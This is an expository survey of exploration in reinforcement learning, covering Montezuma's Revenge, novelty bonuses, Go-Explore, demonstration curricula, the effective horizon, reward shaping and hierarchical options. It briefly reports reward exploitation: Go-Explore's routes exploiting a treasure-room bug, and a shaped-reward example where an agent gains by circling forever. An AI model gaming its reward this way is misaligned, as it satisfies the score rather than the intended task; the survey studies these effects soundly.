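p(get key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(jump over skull) × p(up ladder 3).

The player earns no points until they complete all five movements correctly. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random actions earn a reward only about once every half a million steps. The key is worth 100 points, and opening a door with it is worth another 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

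Finding the key is like opening Simon's silent safe with five dials, because the agent gets no feedback on partial progress. If we assume for illustration that a random attempt lasts 100 steps, the agent gets the key once in 5,000 attempts. Five movements with an 18% chance each would give the same rate. If the agent could keep each finished movement and retry only the next one, it would need fewer than 30 tries on average.

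In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) traces the reputation of Montezuma's Revenge to 2015, when a program called DQN learned many other Atari games but scored 0 on this one. DQN had trained on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. At one decision every four frames, a purely random player would have earned about a hundred rewards in that time. But DQN takes random actions only a small part of the time once training is under way, so it was less likely than a random player to reach the key by chance.

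*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that later programs of the same general kind scored 2,500 points or less on Montezuma's Revenge, even when trained on up to 22 billion frames. These programs did worse on Pitfall, which has 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms and deducts points for touching hazards. They learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start, because almost everything else they tried lost points.

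### A bonus for novelty

One way to signal progress is to reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely seen. In the simplest version, the nth visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts help little when nearly every screen is slightly different, so most programs estimate novelty instead. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The first network predicts poorly on unfamiliar screens, so its prediction error serves as the bonus.

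The agent now earns a reward for reaching the rope, even if it dies a moment later. By 2019, the best programs of this kind averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the average human player's 4,753. One of them completed the first level in 10% of its runs. On Pitfall, none had scored above zero in tests that included some randomness.

Ecoffet and colleagues blamed two problems, which they named detachment and derailment. Detachment means losing the way back to a promising place. In their hypothetical example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to turn east and spends a long time there. As it learns the eastern maze, its policy changes and it forgets the route through the western one. The bonus along that route is already used up, so nothing leads the agent back to the unexplored half. Letting the bonus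 grow back over time may just repeat the problem.

Derailment means failing to return to a known place before exploring from it. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, including the return trip. Suppose a distant room takes 300 exact actions to reach. An agent that replaces 1% of its choices with random ones will get there without a random action about one time in twenty, and at 5% about once in five million attempts. A lower rate makes the trip more reliable, but even at 1% the agent hardly explores once it arrives, because only one action in a hundred is random.

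The best evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a bonus for novelty, and it never earned the reward in 2 billion frames. In all 20 runs they analysed, the agent discovered how to close both fingers around the object, but in 18 of them it had done so at most a tenth as often as it had merely touched the object. Rarer states earned a higher bonus, so the agent had an incentive to return to this subgoal, but it could not do so reliably.

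A novelty bonus therefore helps only to the extent that the agent's policy can return to places where novelty remains. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) keeps RND's measure of novelty but explores without a policy. The program runs many copies of the game at once, and in each copy it picks a random action and mostly repeats it for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a saved state from the copy with the highest score, using novelty to break ties. This search found routes worth 98,249 points on average in Montezuma's Revenge, while RND with an ordinary policy scores 8,152. The programs differ in other ways too, so derailment does not explain the whole gap. The novelty signal was clearly useful, though, because the search failed without it.

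Novelty can also be the wrong thing to reward. Some agents in Montezuma's Revenge jump constantly, because being in mid-air counts as a new state. If part of the screen changes at random, RND may keep treating it as new no matter how often the agent sees it.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both problems by remembering places explicitly. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, starting with only the first. Since storing every possible screen would take too much memory, it shrinks each one to 11 by 8 grey pixels with only a few shades, and treats screens that then look identical as one cell. It repeats four steps:

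1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring cells that seem promising, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the explorer moves in a consistent direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, with the saved state and the actions that led there. If the cell is already in the archive, replace the old route if the new one scores higher, or is shorter with the same score.

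Once a random attempt reaches the foot of the second ladder, later attempts can start there. The program then has to jump over the skull successfully only once from a nearby cell, without having to repeat the ladders and the rope. The saved state preserves the completed subgoal, just as a dial stays where the burglar left it. The exploration phase uses no neural network.

In the 2019 experiments, this search completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, using 1.2 billion frames per run. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the explorer stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. Ecoffet and colleagues excluded such routes from the next phase.

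The search produces a list of actions that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore trains a network to play with sticky actions, a standard test in which the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The final networks averaged 43,763 points. A revised version in 2021 scored 43,791. When its cells recorded the explorer's room, position, level and keys, it scored 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

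Go-Explore needs a useful way of grouping states as well as the ability to restore them. UCT, a standard planning algorithm, can also return to earlier states of the game, but it scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge because there are too many states to search. Each of Go-Explore's cells must group enough screens to keep the archive manageable, but not so many that there are no new cells to find.

Pitfall shows how a poor grouping can limit a search. Many of its rooms look nearly the same but require different actions, so the small grey images merged places that the search needed to keep apart. In 2019, the program found 22 rooms and no treasure. With twice as many shades of grey, it reached up to 30 rooms before running out of memory. When the cells recorded the room number and position, it visited all 255 rooms, and the trained networks averaged 59,494 points. The 2021 version adjusted the size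 and shading of its images automatically during the search. It scored 6,954 without being given the room number, about the same as an average human, and 102,571 with it.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the method without restored states, so that a policy had to return to the chosen cell by playing the game with sticky actions. The policy follows the recorded route one cell at a time and earns a small reward for each cell it reaches, which divides the return into subgoals. When the cells recorded room and position, the method averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both scores are far below those with restored states, although they were still rising when training ended. By the end of training, exploring with the policy had found about four times as many new cells as exploring with random actions, because the policy learned how to pass an obstacle and could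 use that skill elsewhere.

Restoring states can also preserve progress that no policy could repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. A search that saves every lucky step will eventually get across between the cars. This route is shorter than the one over the bridge, so it replaces the safe route in the archive. But the cars move differently each time, so the network may never learn to cross reliably. A robot that had to walk back to each point on the highway would probably never get across that way, and would find the bridge instead.

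### Starting near the end of a demonstration

Salimans and Chen used restored states differently. They recorded one successful game and began training with the explorer right in front of the first key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once the agent could do this consistently, they moved the start back to halfway up the last ladder, then to the far side of the skull, then to the rope, and so on. (They describe the first room as an illustration. The actual training began near the end of the whole recording.)

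At each stage, the agent has already learned nearly everything that comes after its starting point. If it starts just before the skull, it needs luck only for the jump, because it can already climb the ladder and take the key. The expected number of attempts is therefore roughly

1/p(ladder 3) + 1/p(skull) + 1/p(ladder 2) + 1/p(rope) + 1/p(ladder 1),

so the method turns a product into a sum without adding any reward.

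Salimans and Chen tested this on the blind cliff walk, a simple task with N positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall and start again, with a reward only at the end. A random agent succeeds about once in 2^N attempts, or once in a million when N is 20. If training starts from the end, the agent needs about two attempts to find each right action, or 40 in all, assuming that it learns from a single success. Salimans and Chen state that the training time grows with the square of N, and their experiments agree. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), an OpenAI post about the same work, describes the growth as linear. Both can be right, because the number of attempts grows in proportion to N while each attempt also gets longer.

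On the real game, the program moved the starting point earlier in the demonstration whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstration's score from that point. Training took 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration, partly because it collected more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about.

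Earlier researchers had started agents from recorded states, but they had not moved the starting point gradually from the end of the recording towards the beginning. Salimans and Chen found that the recording was of little use without this curriculum. A schedule fixed in advance was not enough for a game this hard, so the starting point had to move at the pace of the agent's learning.

The method needs a recording of a successful run and a game that can start from any point in it. Imitation methods do not need to restore game states, and train the agent to reproduce what a human player did. The best imitation scores that Salimans and Chen list are 29,384 from recorded games and 41,098 from YouTube videos. Go-Explore finds its own routes, so it needs no human recording, and then trains its networks with the backward method.

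Learning from a single recording was unreliable. With sticky actions, Salimans and Chen's agent averaged only 10,000 points, and they could not get the method to work on Pitfall or Gravitar. Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded in only 40% of their attempts to train a network from one of Go-Explore's routes. When they trained it on ten different routes at once, all five attempts succeeded. Using several routes probably helps because the agent rarely reproduces any one of them exactly, so it also has to learn what to do in similar states.

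### Current results

Mhammedi and Cohan combine all three ideas by choosing states for their novelty, restoring them directly, and then using the backward method to turn the best routes into a policy. Their program needs no hand-designed cells and can explore with sticky actions. Its final policies average 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall, where the maximum score is about 112,000.

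| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Novelty bonus (RND) | 8,152 | −3 |
| Backward from one human demonstration | 10,000 | Training failed |
| Go-Explore, cells from small images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from room and position, no restored states | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Go-Explore, cells from room and position | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

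(The programs' scores are all with sticky actions.)

Novelty bonuses have also improved. Mhammedi and Cohan cite a recent method, BYOL-Hindsight, that scores roughly 14,500 on Montezuma's Revenge and 16,200 on Pitfall without restoring states. The Pitfall score is a clear advance, since such methods once scored nothing there, but BYOL-Hindsight still scores far below methods that restore states during training.

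Finding a good route is no longer the most demanding step. In their experiments, Mhammedi and Cohan used far more frames to train a policy to follow the routes than to find them. To make this training easier, they cut each Atari route into ten segments at points where the agent earns a reward, and trained on all the segments at once.

The search still uses some knowledge of each task. On Pitfall, for example, it treats any loss of points as a dead end. Mhammedi and Cohan also applied it to a simulated robot hand that has to open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball and is rewarded only for finishing. During the search, they added one reward for first touching the handle, hammer or ball. The final policies, trained without this added reward, succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials.

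Better ways of choosing where to return do not always help. Carlson's program gives priority to archived places that surround an area the agent has never entered. It found the goal in 167 of 189 artificial worlds, compared with 152 for Go-Explore. It scored no higher than Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge, because the game has few such enclosed areas.

When a game rewards enough intermediate achievements, ordinary reinforcement learning can now earn much of the available reward without restored states or demonstrations. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a policy from scratch on Craftax, a survival game that rewards players for many separate achievements, such as making tools and defeating enemies. After 20 billion steps, the policy earned 71% of the maximum reward.

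Language models begin with a much better prior. A model that has read about keys and doors doesn't have to discover by accident that one opens the other. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a long and intricate dungeon game, on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). The model wrote its own software for playing and kept notes in files. The prior does not make the game easy, because, as Kenny points out, models can often explain a danger in NetHack correctly and then fail to act on it.

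OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Knowledge of a particular game helps less there, because the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. These notes partly served the same purpose as Go-Explore's archive, since they let the model continue from what it had already worked out.

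## Testing predictors of difficulty on 155 environments and a laser maze

Montezuma's Revenge was hard because random play almost never reaches its first reward. Predicting which tasks reinforcement learning will solve is more difficult than explaining a failure in hindsight, because a program that fails on one game may quickly master another with just as many decisions and actions. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested several measures of difficulty on 155 environments. The best predictor was a new one, the effective horizon, which depends on how much an agent can learn from random play.

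An action's value under random play is the average total reward an agent collects if it takes that action and then acts at random until the episode ends. In 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest such value is the best possible policy, even though this rule judges every action by how an unskilled player would follow it up.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a race where the rule fails. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. One branch of the ridge leads quickly to the finish and earns a reward of 1, while the other ends in a chasm and earns 0. Both branches through the forest are slower and earn 3/4 on average. Under random play the ridge is worth 1/2 and the forest 3/4, so the rule picks the forest. The runner has to compare pairs of choices to see that the ridge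 is better, since its best pair earns 1.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings: k, the number of steps it looks ahead, and m, the number of random episodes it uses to judge each option. At each decision, GORP does the following:

1. List every possible sequence of k actions.
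2. For each sequence, play m episodes that carry out the sequence and then continue at random to the end. Average their total rewards.
3. Permanently adopt the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next decision.

Every episode starts from the beginning, so GORP first repeats the actions it has already adopted. In the race, GORP with k = 1 and many episodes takes the forest, and with k = 2 it takes the ridge.

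With A actions and T decisions, GORP plays A^k × m episodes of T steps at each decision, or T² × A^k × m steps in total. This equals T² × A^H, where

H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the lowest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. It is the number of steps GORP looks ahead, plus the number of random episodes it uses, converted into steps. In the worst case, a learner has to try about half of all A^T action sequences, a number that grows exponentially with the full horizon T. If H is much smaller than T, the task is far easier than the worst case for its length.

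Suppose a task has six decisions with ten options each, only one of them right, and gives a reward only after six right actions. An episode that starts with the right action and continues at random then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of earning the reward. With k = 1, GORP needs about 59,000 episodes per action for an even chance of success, so the effective horizon is 1 + log₁₀ 59,000, or about 5.8, close to the full six. The whole search takes about 21 million steps. Looking further ahead, with a larger k, reduces the number of episodes but does not help overall.

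Now suppose each right action earns 1 immediately, until the first mistake. The right first action always earns at least 1 and the others earn nothing, so one episode per action is enough. The effective horizon is 1, and the search takes 360 steps.

If the game instead adds up the rewards and gives them all at the end, the effective horizon is still 1, because GORP compares only the totals for whole episodes. By this measure, delaying the reward doesn't make the task harder as long as the reward reflects how far the agent got. The original version is hard because nearly every episode ends with the same total.

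### How well the measure predicted PPO

The 155 environments consist of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the procedurally generated Procgen games, and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. All are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 200 decisions so that a program could list every reachable state, of which the largest environments had tens of millions.

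They then trained two standard programs for 5 million steps in each environment. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, adjusts its policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. DQN, the program that scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, learns to estimate the value of each action. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments where choosing actions by their random-play values was optimal, and in 15 of the other 51.

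Each measure of difficulty gives an estimate of how many steps training should take. The table compares these estimates with PPO's results.

| Measure | What it depends on | Rank correlation with PPO's training time | Typical error, as a factor | Success or failure predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Decisions and actions | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Covering length | Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
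| Effective planning window | How many steps ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| State count | States, actions and decisions | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | Lookahead and random episodes | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. The estimate based on the number of states had the smallest typical error, but it was a poor predictor of which environments were harder. Using DQN's training time to predict PPO's gave a correlation of 0.77 and an accuracy of 85%, and the effective horizon did about as well.

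In the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, for example, the agent has three actions to choose from and the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With these values, the formula gives at most 184 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10^25. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The effective horizon can also account for a learner's prior. If GORP continues its episodes with a good pretrained policy instead of random actions, it reaches rewards more often, which lowers the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies in 82 environments and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in training time. Most of the rival measures do not depend on the starting policy.

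The effective horizon is more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them. Calculating it requires a complete table of the environment, and anyone who has such a table can work out the best policy directly. Such a table is not feasible for full-length Atari games, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the programs' scores. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games, and beat one of them in three more. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar states.

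### Random environments and later tests

In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorising a list of actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed this possibility by making the environments repeat some actions at random, as in the sticky-action tests on Montezuma's Revenge. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 environments.

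They replaced it with an algorithm called SQIRL, which trains a neural network to predict the total reward of random play from any state and action. Because the network generalises, SQIRL can evaluate an action without returning to exactly the same state. To look further ahead, it retrains the network up to four times, each time assuming that the agent will choose the best action for one more step before acting at random.

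SQIRL solved 69 environments, DQN solved 76 and PPO solved 96. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both DQN and PPO solved, and none that both failed to solve. Its training time had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, while the correlation between DQN's and PPO's was only 0.48. This suggests that PPO succeeds for much the same reasons as SQIRL. But the evidence is less direct than in the first study, because it compares algorithms with each other rather than with a calculated horizon, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned k and m separately for each environment.

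They also redefined the effective horizon to cover random environments. The new formula is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If there are ten actions and the difference is 0.1, the second term adds two steps to k. If the difference is 0.01, it adds four, because an agent needs about a hundred times as many episodes to detect the difference.

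He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that choosing the action with the highest random-play value is always optimal in deterministic tasks where no two sequences of actions lead to the same state and the reward is all or nothing. A language model writing the answer to a maths problem is doing such a task. The proof works because an action has a value above zero only if some continuation leads to a correct answer, so an agent that keeps choosing the highest value will reach one. The six-decision task with a single reward at the end also meets these conditions, but its effective horizon is 5.8. Although looking one step ahead is enough in principle, a learner may need an enormous number of attempts to find out which values are above zero.

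Other measures have done less well in later tests. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposed running many networks with random weights and measuring how strongly the weights determine the reward. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested this measure on simulated robot-arm tasks whose order of difficulty was known. It rated a two-joint arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm. A variant rated tasks that reward only reaching the target as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer to it.

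The kind of input an agent receives also affects how difficult a task is. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on the same environments with different kinds of input, such as a short list of numbers or an image. The kind of input often affected performance more than the environment's underlying difficulty did, and measures calculated from a table of states cannot capture this effect.

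### Why the frequency of reward misleads

Researchers often call a task hard simply because its rewards are sparse. To test this idea, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define reward density as the share of all possible transitions between states that earn more than the ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

They built a 5-by-5 maze with 101 transitions, three of which lead to the exit and earn a reward. In four other versions, they blocked between one and four unrewarded transitions. This raised the density of rewarded transitions from 3/101 to as much as 3/97, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. The result held with limits of 12, 13 and 14 steps per episode.

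The density rose by only about 4%, so the maze is a counterexample and does not show that density is useless in general. But density has a basic flaw as a measure of difficulty, because it counts rewarded transitions regardless of how hard they are to reach. It also leaves out what a reward reveals. In the six-decision task, giving the tally at the end removes most rewards but does not change the effective horizon.

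Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that it matters more whether the agent earns anything for the steps it cannot avoid. They define a bottleneck as the smallest set of transitions that an agent would have to lose for the goal to become unreachable from the start. If the only way to the goal is across a river with two bridges, and no part of the route is narrower, the two crossings form a bottleneck. The bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the ordinary reward. (Taken literally, this covers only the narrowest point. If a second river with three bridges lies further on, crossing it is just as necessary, but it is not a bottleneck by this definition.)

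### Crossing the lasers

Molinghen and Lenaerts tested how learning programs handle unrewarded bottlenecks, using a cooperative game in which four agents have to cross a grid with coloured lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a laser of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point. A death subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Crossing a laser earns no points, although the team cannot finish without doing so.

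They trained five programs for 4 million steps on a map with three lasers. The simplest, VDN, adds up the agents' value estimates to get one for the team. Two of the others use subgoals. MASER selects past states with a high expected reward and gives the agents a bonus for returning to them. HAVEN trains a higher-level policy to set subgoals for the agents. Neither got agents to the exits more often than VDN did. *Laser Learning Environment* (2024), which introduced the game, reports that novelty bonuses were not enough either.

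When Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, all five programs learned to complete the map, so they were able to coordinate the agents. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that MASER and HAVEN had failed without these rewards because they use rewards to identify subgoals, and so cannot find a subgoal that has never led to one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only two such programs on a single map.

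### Potential-based shaping

Molinghen and Lenaerts needed to reward the crossings without changing which policy is best, so they used potential-based shaping. It adds the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the theorem that Murphy reports, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the bonuses change every policy's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. In tasks that end, this requires the potential to be zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

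Klassen (2016), in slides about the 1999 paper, illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point per move. If a designer adds 3 points for every forward move, riding one step forward and one back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back loses an extra 3 points, and the round trip loses 2 points in total, as it did without any bonus.

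Ng and colleagues also built potentials from subgoals. In one task, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is −(4.5 − n) × t/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. With t = 50, each flag raises the potential by 10, roughly the number of steps each stage should take.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping can also act as a prior. If a learner keeps a table of values for each action in each state, and starts with Φ(s) added to every value for state s, it makes exactly the same updates as a learner that receives the bonuses. For most ways of choosing actions, it also behaves identically. A designer can therefore supply a useful potential through either the rewards or the learner's initial values.

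Bonuses that satisfy the condition about final states would not help GORP, because they change the total reward of every episode from a given state by the same amount. They can help only learners that use rewards before the episode ends. If episodes can end at different potentials, for example because time runs out, bonuses may help GORP too, since the total reward then depends on how far the agent got.

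Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested whether the effective horizon predicts the benefit of shaping, using 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the planning window, the correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon's predictions for PPO were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.3. The effective horizon was therefore much better at comparing different environments than at predicting how much shaping would help.

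### Delaying the reward for a subgoal

In a second laser experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts varied the time between a crossing and its reward. They trained VDN for 300,000 steps on a smaller map with two lasers, and gave the reward either immediately or one to four steps later. If an episode ran out of time, the agents received any outstanding rewards at once, so the reward density was the same for every delay.

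The agents learned a good policy much faster with immediate rewards than without them. The longer the delay, the worse the policy they learned, even though the longest delay was only four steps in episodes of up to 28.

This seems to conflict with the effective horizon, which delays don't affect. The two kinds of learner probably differ because they use rewards differently. GORP evaluates each sequence of actions by all the reward that follows it, while VDN updates its estimate for each state from its estimate for the next one, so information about a late reward must pass back through every step in between. The experiment covers only one program on one small map, and longer training might have narrowed the differences. Still, it shows that the timing of a subgoal's reward can affect learning even when the rewards are equally frequent.

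A designer can reward a crossing only if they know that it is a subgoal. Molinghen and Lenaerts also tried to find bottlenecks automatically by recording agents' transitions during random exploration and looking for narrow links between well-connected groups of states. On a simple map with one obvious bottleneck, this worked very well for one agent and less clearly for two. With three agents, the method no longer found the bottleneck, probably because there were so many combinations of positions that the agents rarely visited the same one twice.

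## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and where its gains come from

Rewarding the laser crossings let the agents learn the map, but they still had to choose every step on the way to each laser. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent makes decisions at two or more levels. A higher-level policy chooses a subgoal or a behaviour, and a lower-level policy carries it out over many steps. Such agents have solved tasks on which non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. But experiments that test the parts of the hierarchy separately suggest that much of this success comes from better exploration, which simpler methods can also provide.

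### Choosing among options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option, the standard way of describing a long action. An option consists of the states in which it may start, the policy it follows, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door, for example, may start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. A macro-action with a fixed list of moves is a simple kind of option, but an option can also react to what happens along the way. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step.

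Their main example is a grid of four rooms, which four hallway cells connect in a ring. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and one move in three goes in the wrong direction. Each room also has two options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in the room to one of the room's two hallways. If the goal is in a hallway, the agent can reach it with at most two options, choosing between two each time. Ignoring the wrong moves, there are 4^12, or about 17 million, possible sequences of twelve single moves, but only four possible sequences of two options.

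Sutton and colleagues computed the value of every cell in repeated rounds, updating each cell from the values of the cells that a single decision could reach. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round, but with the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no hallway option ends. A program that planned with the hallway options alone could never solve this task. When it planned with both options and single moves, its values were nearly right everywhere after four updates, whereas four updates with single moves alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal. Agents that learned by trial and error also found the goal much faster with the options, even in their first episode.

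### How options can make search worse

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used the same four rooms and found that options could slow learning. Their agent had four options, each taking the best route to one doorway, and could start any of them from anywhere in the grid. The goal was near a corner of the last room, at least five steps from the nearest doorway. The agent that had these options from the start learned more slowly than one with only single moves.

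The trouble came before the first reward, when the agent was choosing at random. About half of its choices were options, and each one took it back to a doorway. The chance of making five choices in a row without picking an option is about 1 in 30, and for ten in a row it is about 1 in 900. Even then, the single moves still have to lead to the goal. (In the earlier experiment, the options worked only within a room and the goal was in the middle of one, which probably made this problem milder.)

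The same options became useful when Jong and colleagues withheld them for the first 20 episodes, or made them unavailable in the room with the goal. Another agent, which could use only options outside that room and only single moves inside it, also learned quickly because it mostly had to learn about the doorways and the goal room instead of all 104 cells. But a designer has to know which room contains the goal to restrict the options this way. Jong and colleagues asked how an agent could discover such a shortcut without first exploring the rooms that the shortcut lets it skip.

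Jong and colleagues also questioned whether options were responsible for some earlier successes. Many programs had learned their options by experience replay, which means reusing stored experience to make further updates. Jong and colleagues gave one agent the doorways as subgoals after 20 episodes and let it use replay to learn an option for each. Another agent, which had no options but made the same number of updates by replaying its experience, improved just as much.

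Extra options give the agent more choices at every decision, which makes learning harder even when none of the options leads it astray. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this effect for deterministic tasks with a single reward at the goal. They measure the difficulty of learning from existing experience as the number of available actions multiplied by the average number of decisions in the shortest solution. Their measure of exploration difficulty depends on the chance that random choices reach the goal.

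Suppose a task has four possible moves and one twelve-move solution, in which the same three-move sequence occurs three times. A macro-action for that sequence shortens the solution to six decisions. The table compares adding this macro-action alone, adding it with seven useless ones, and adding eight useless ones. For simplicity, it counts only the shortest solution.

| Available actions | Decisions needed | Learning difficulty | Random attempts per success |
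|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 12 | 48 | 17 million |
| 4 moves, 1 useful macro-action | 6 | 30 | 16,000 |
| 4 moves, 1 useful and 7 useless | 6 | 72 | 3 million |
| 4 moves, 8 useless | 12 | 144 | 8.9 trillion |

With one useful macro-action among eight, exploration becomes easier but learning from experience becomes harder. This fits Li and colleagues' general finding that skills help exploration more than they help learning. They also proved that the possible gain is smaller when solutions contain fewer repeated patterns, and that in some environments adding macro-actions always hurts. Korf's table for the Rubik's Cube avoided adding extra choices, because the position of one piece determined which of the 238 macros to use.

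### Taking a hierarchy apart

Researchers usually give three reasons for using a hierarchy. Exploration should be easier because the agent tries whole behaviours instead of single moves. Credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a reward) should be easier because there are fewer decisions to consider. The agent should also be able to reuse a behaviour in other tasks.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the claims about exploration and credit assignment on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The four tasks were to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a large block aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target in the open, and push a small block through a maze to a target. Every ten steps, their best hierarchical program, HIRO, chose a new position for the robot to head for,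 and a lower-level policy controlled the joints. HIRO did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

They first varied how long HIRO kept each target position while exploring, and separately how many steps each of its higher-level training updates covered. Keeping a target for longer helped somewhat in three of the four tasks. One reason to expect this is that persistent movement covers more ground. A random walker that picks a new direction at each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 steps from its starting point, or about 32 if it keeps each direction for ten steps. Training updates that covered more than one step were crucial in two tasks, but covering many more steps had no clear benefit.

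Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one, drawing 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. The ordinary agent matched the hierarchical one in three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor. If the hierarchy itself made learning easier, the ordinary agent should have lagged behind even with good experience to learn from. To do this well, it needed multi-step rewards, which update an action's value from the rewards over several steps instead of one (three worked best). An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards without the hierarchical agent's experience made no progress.

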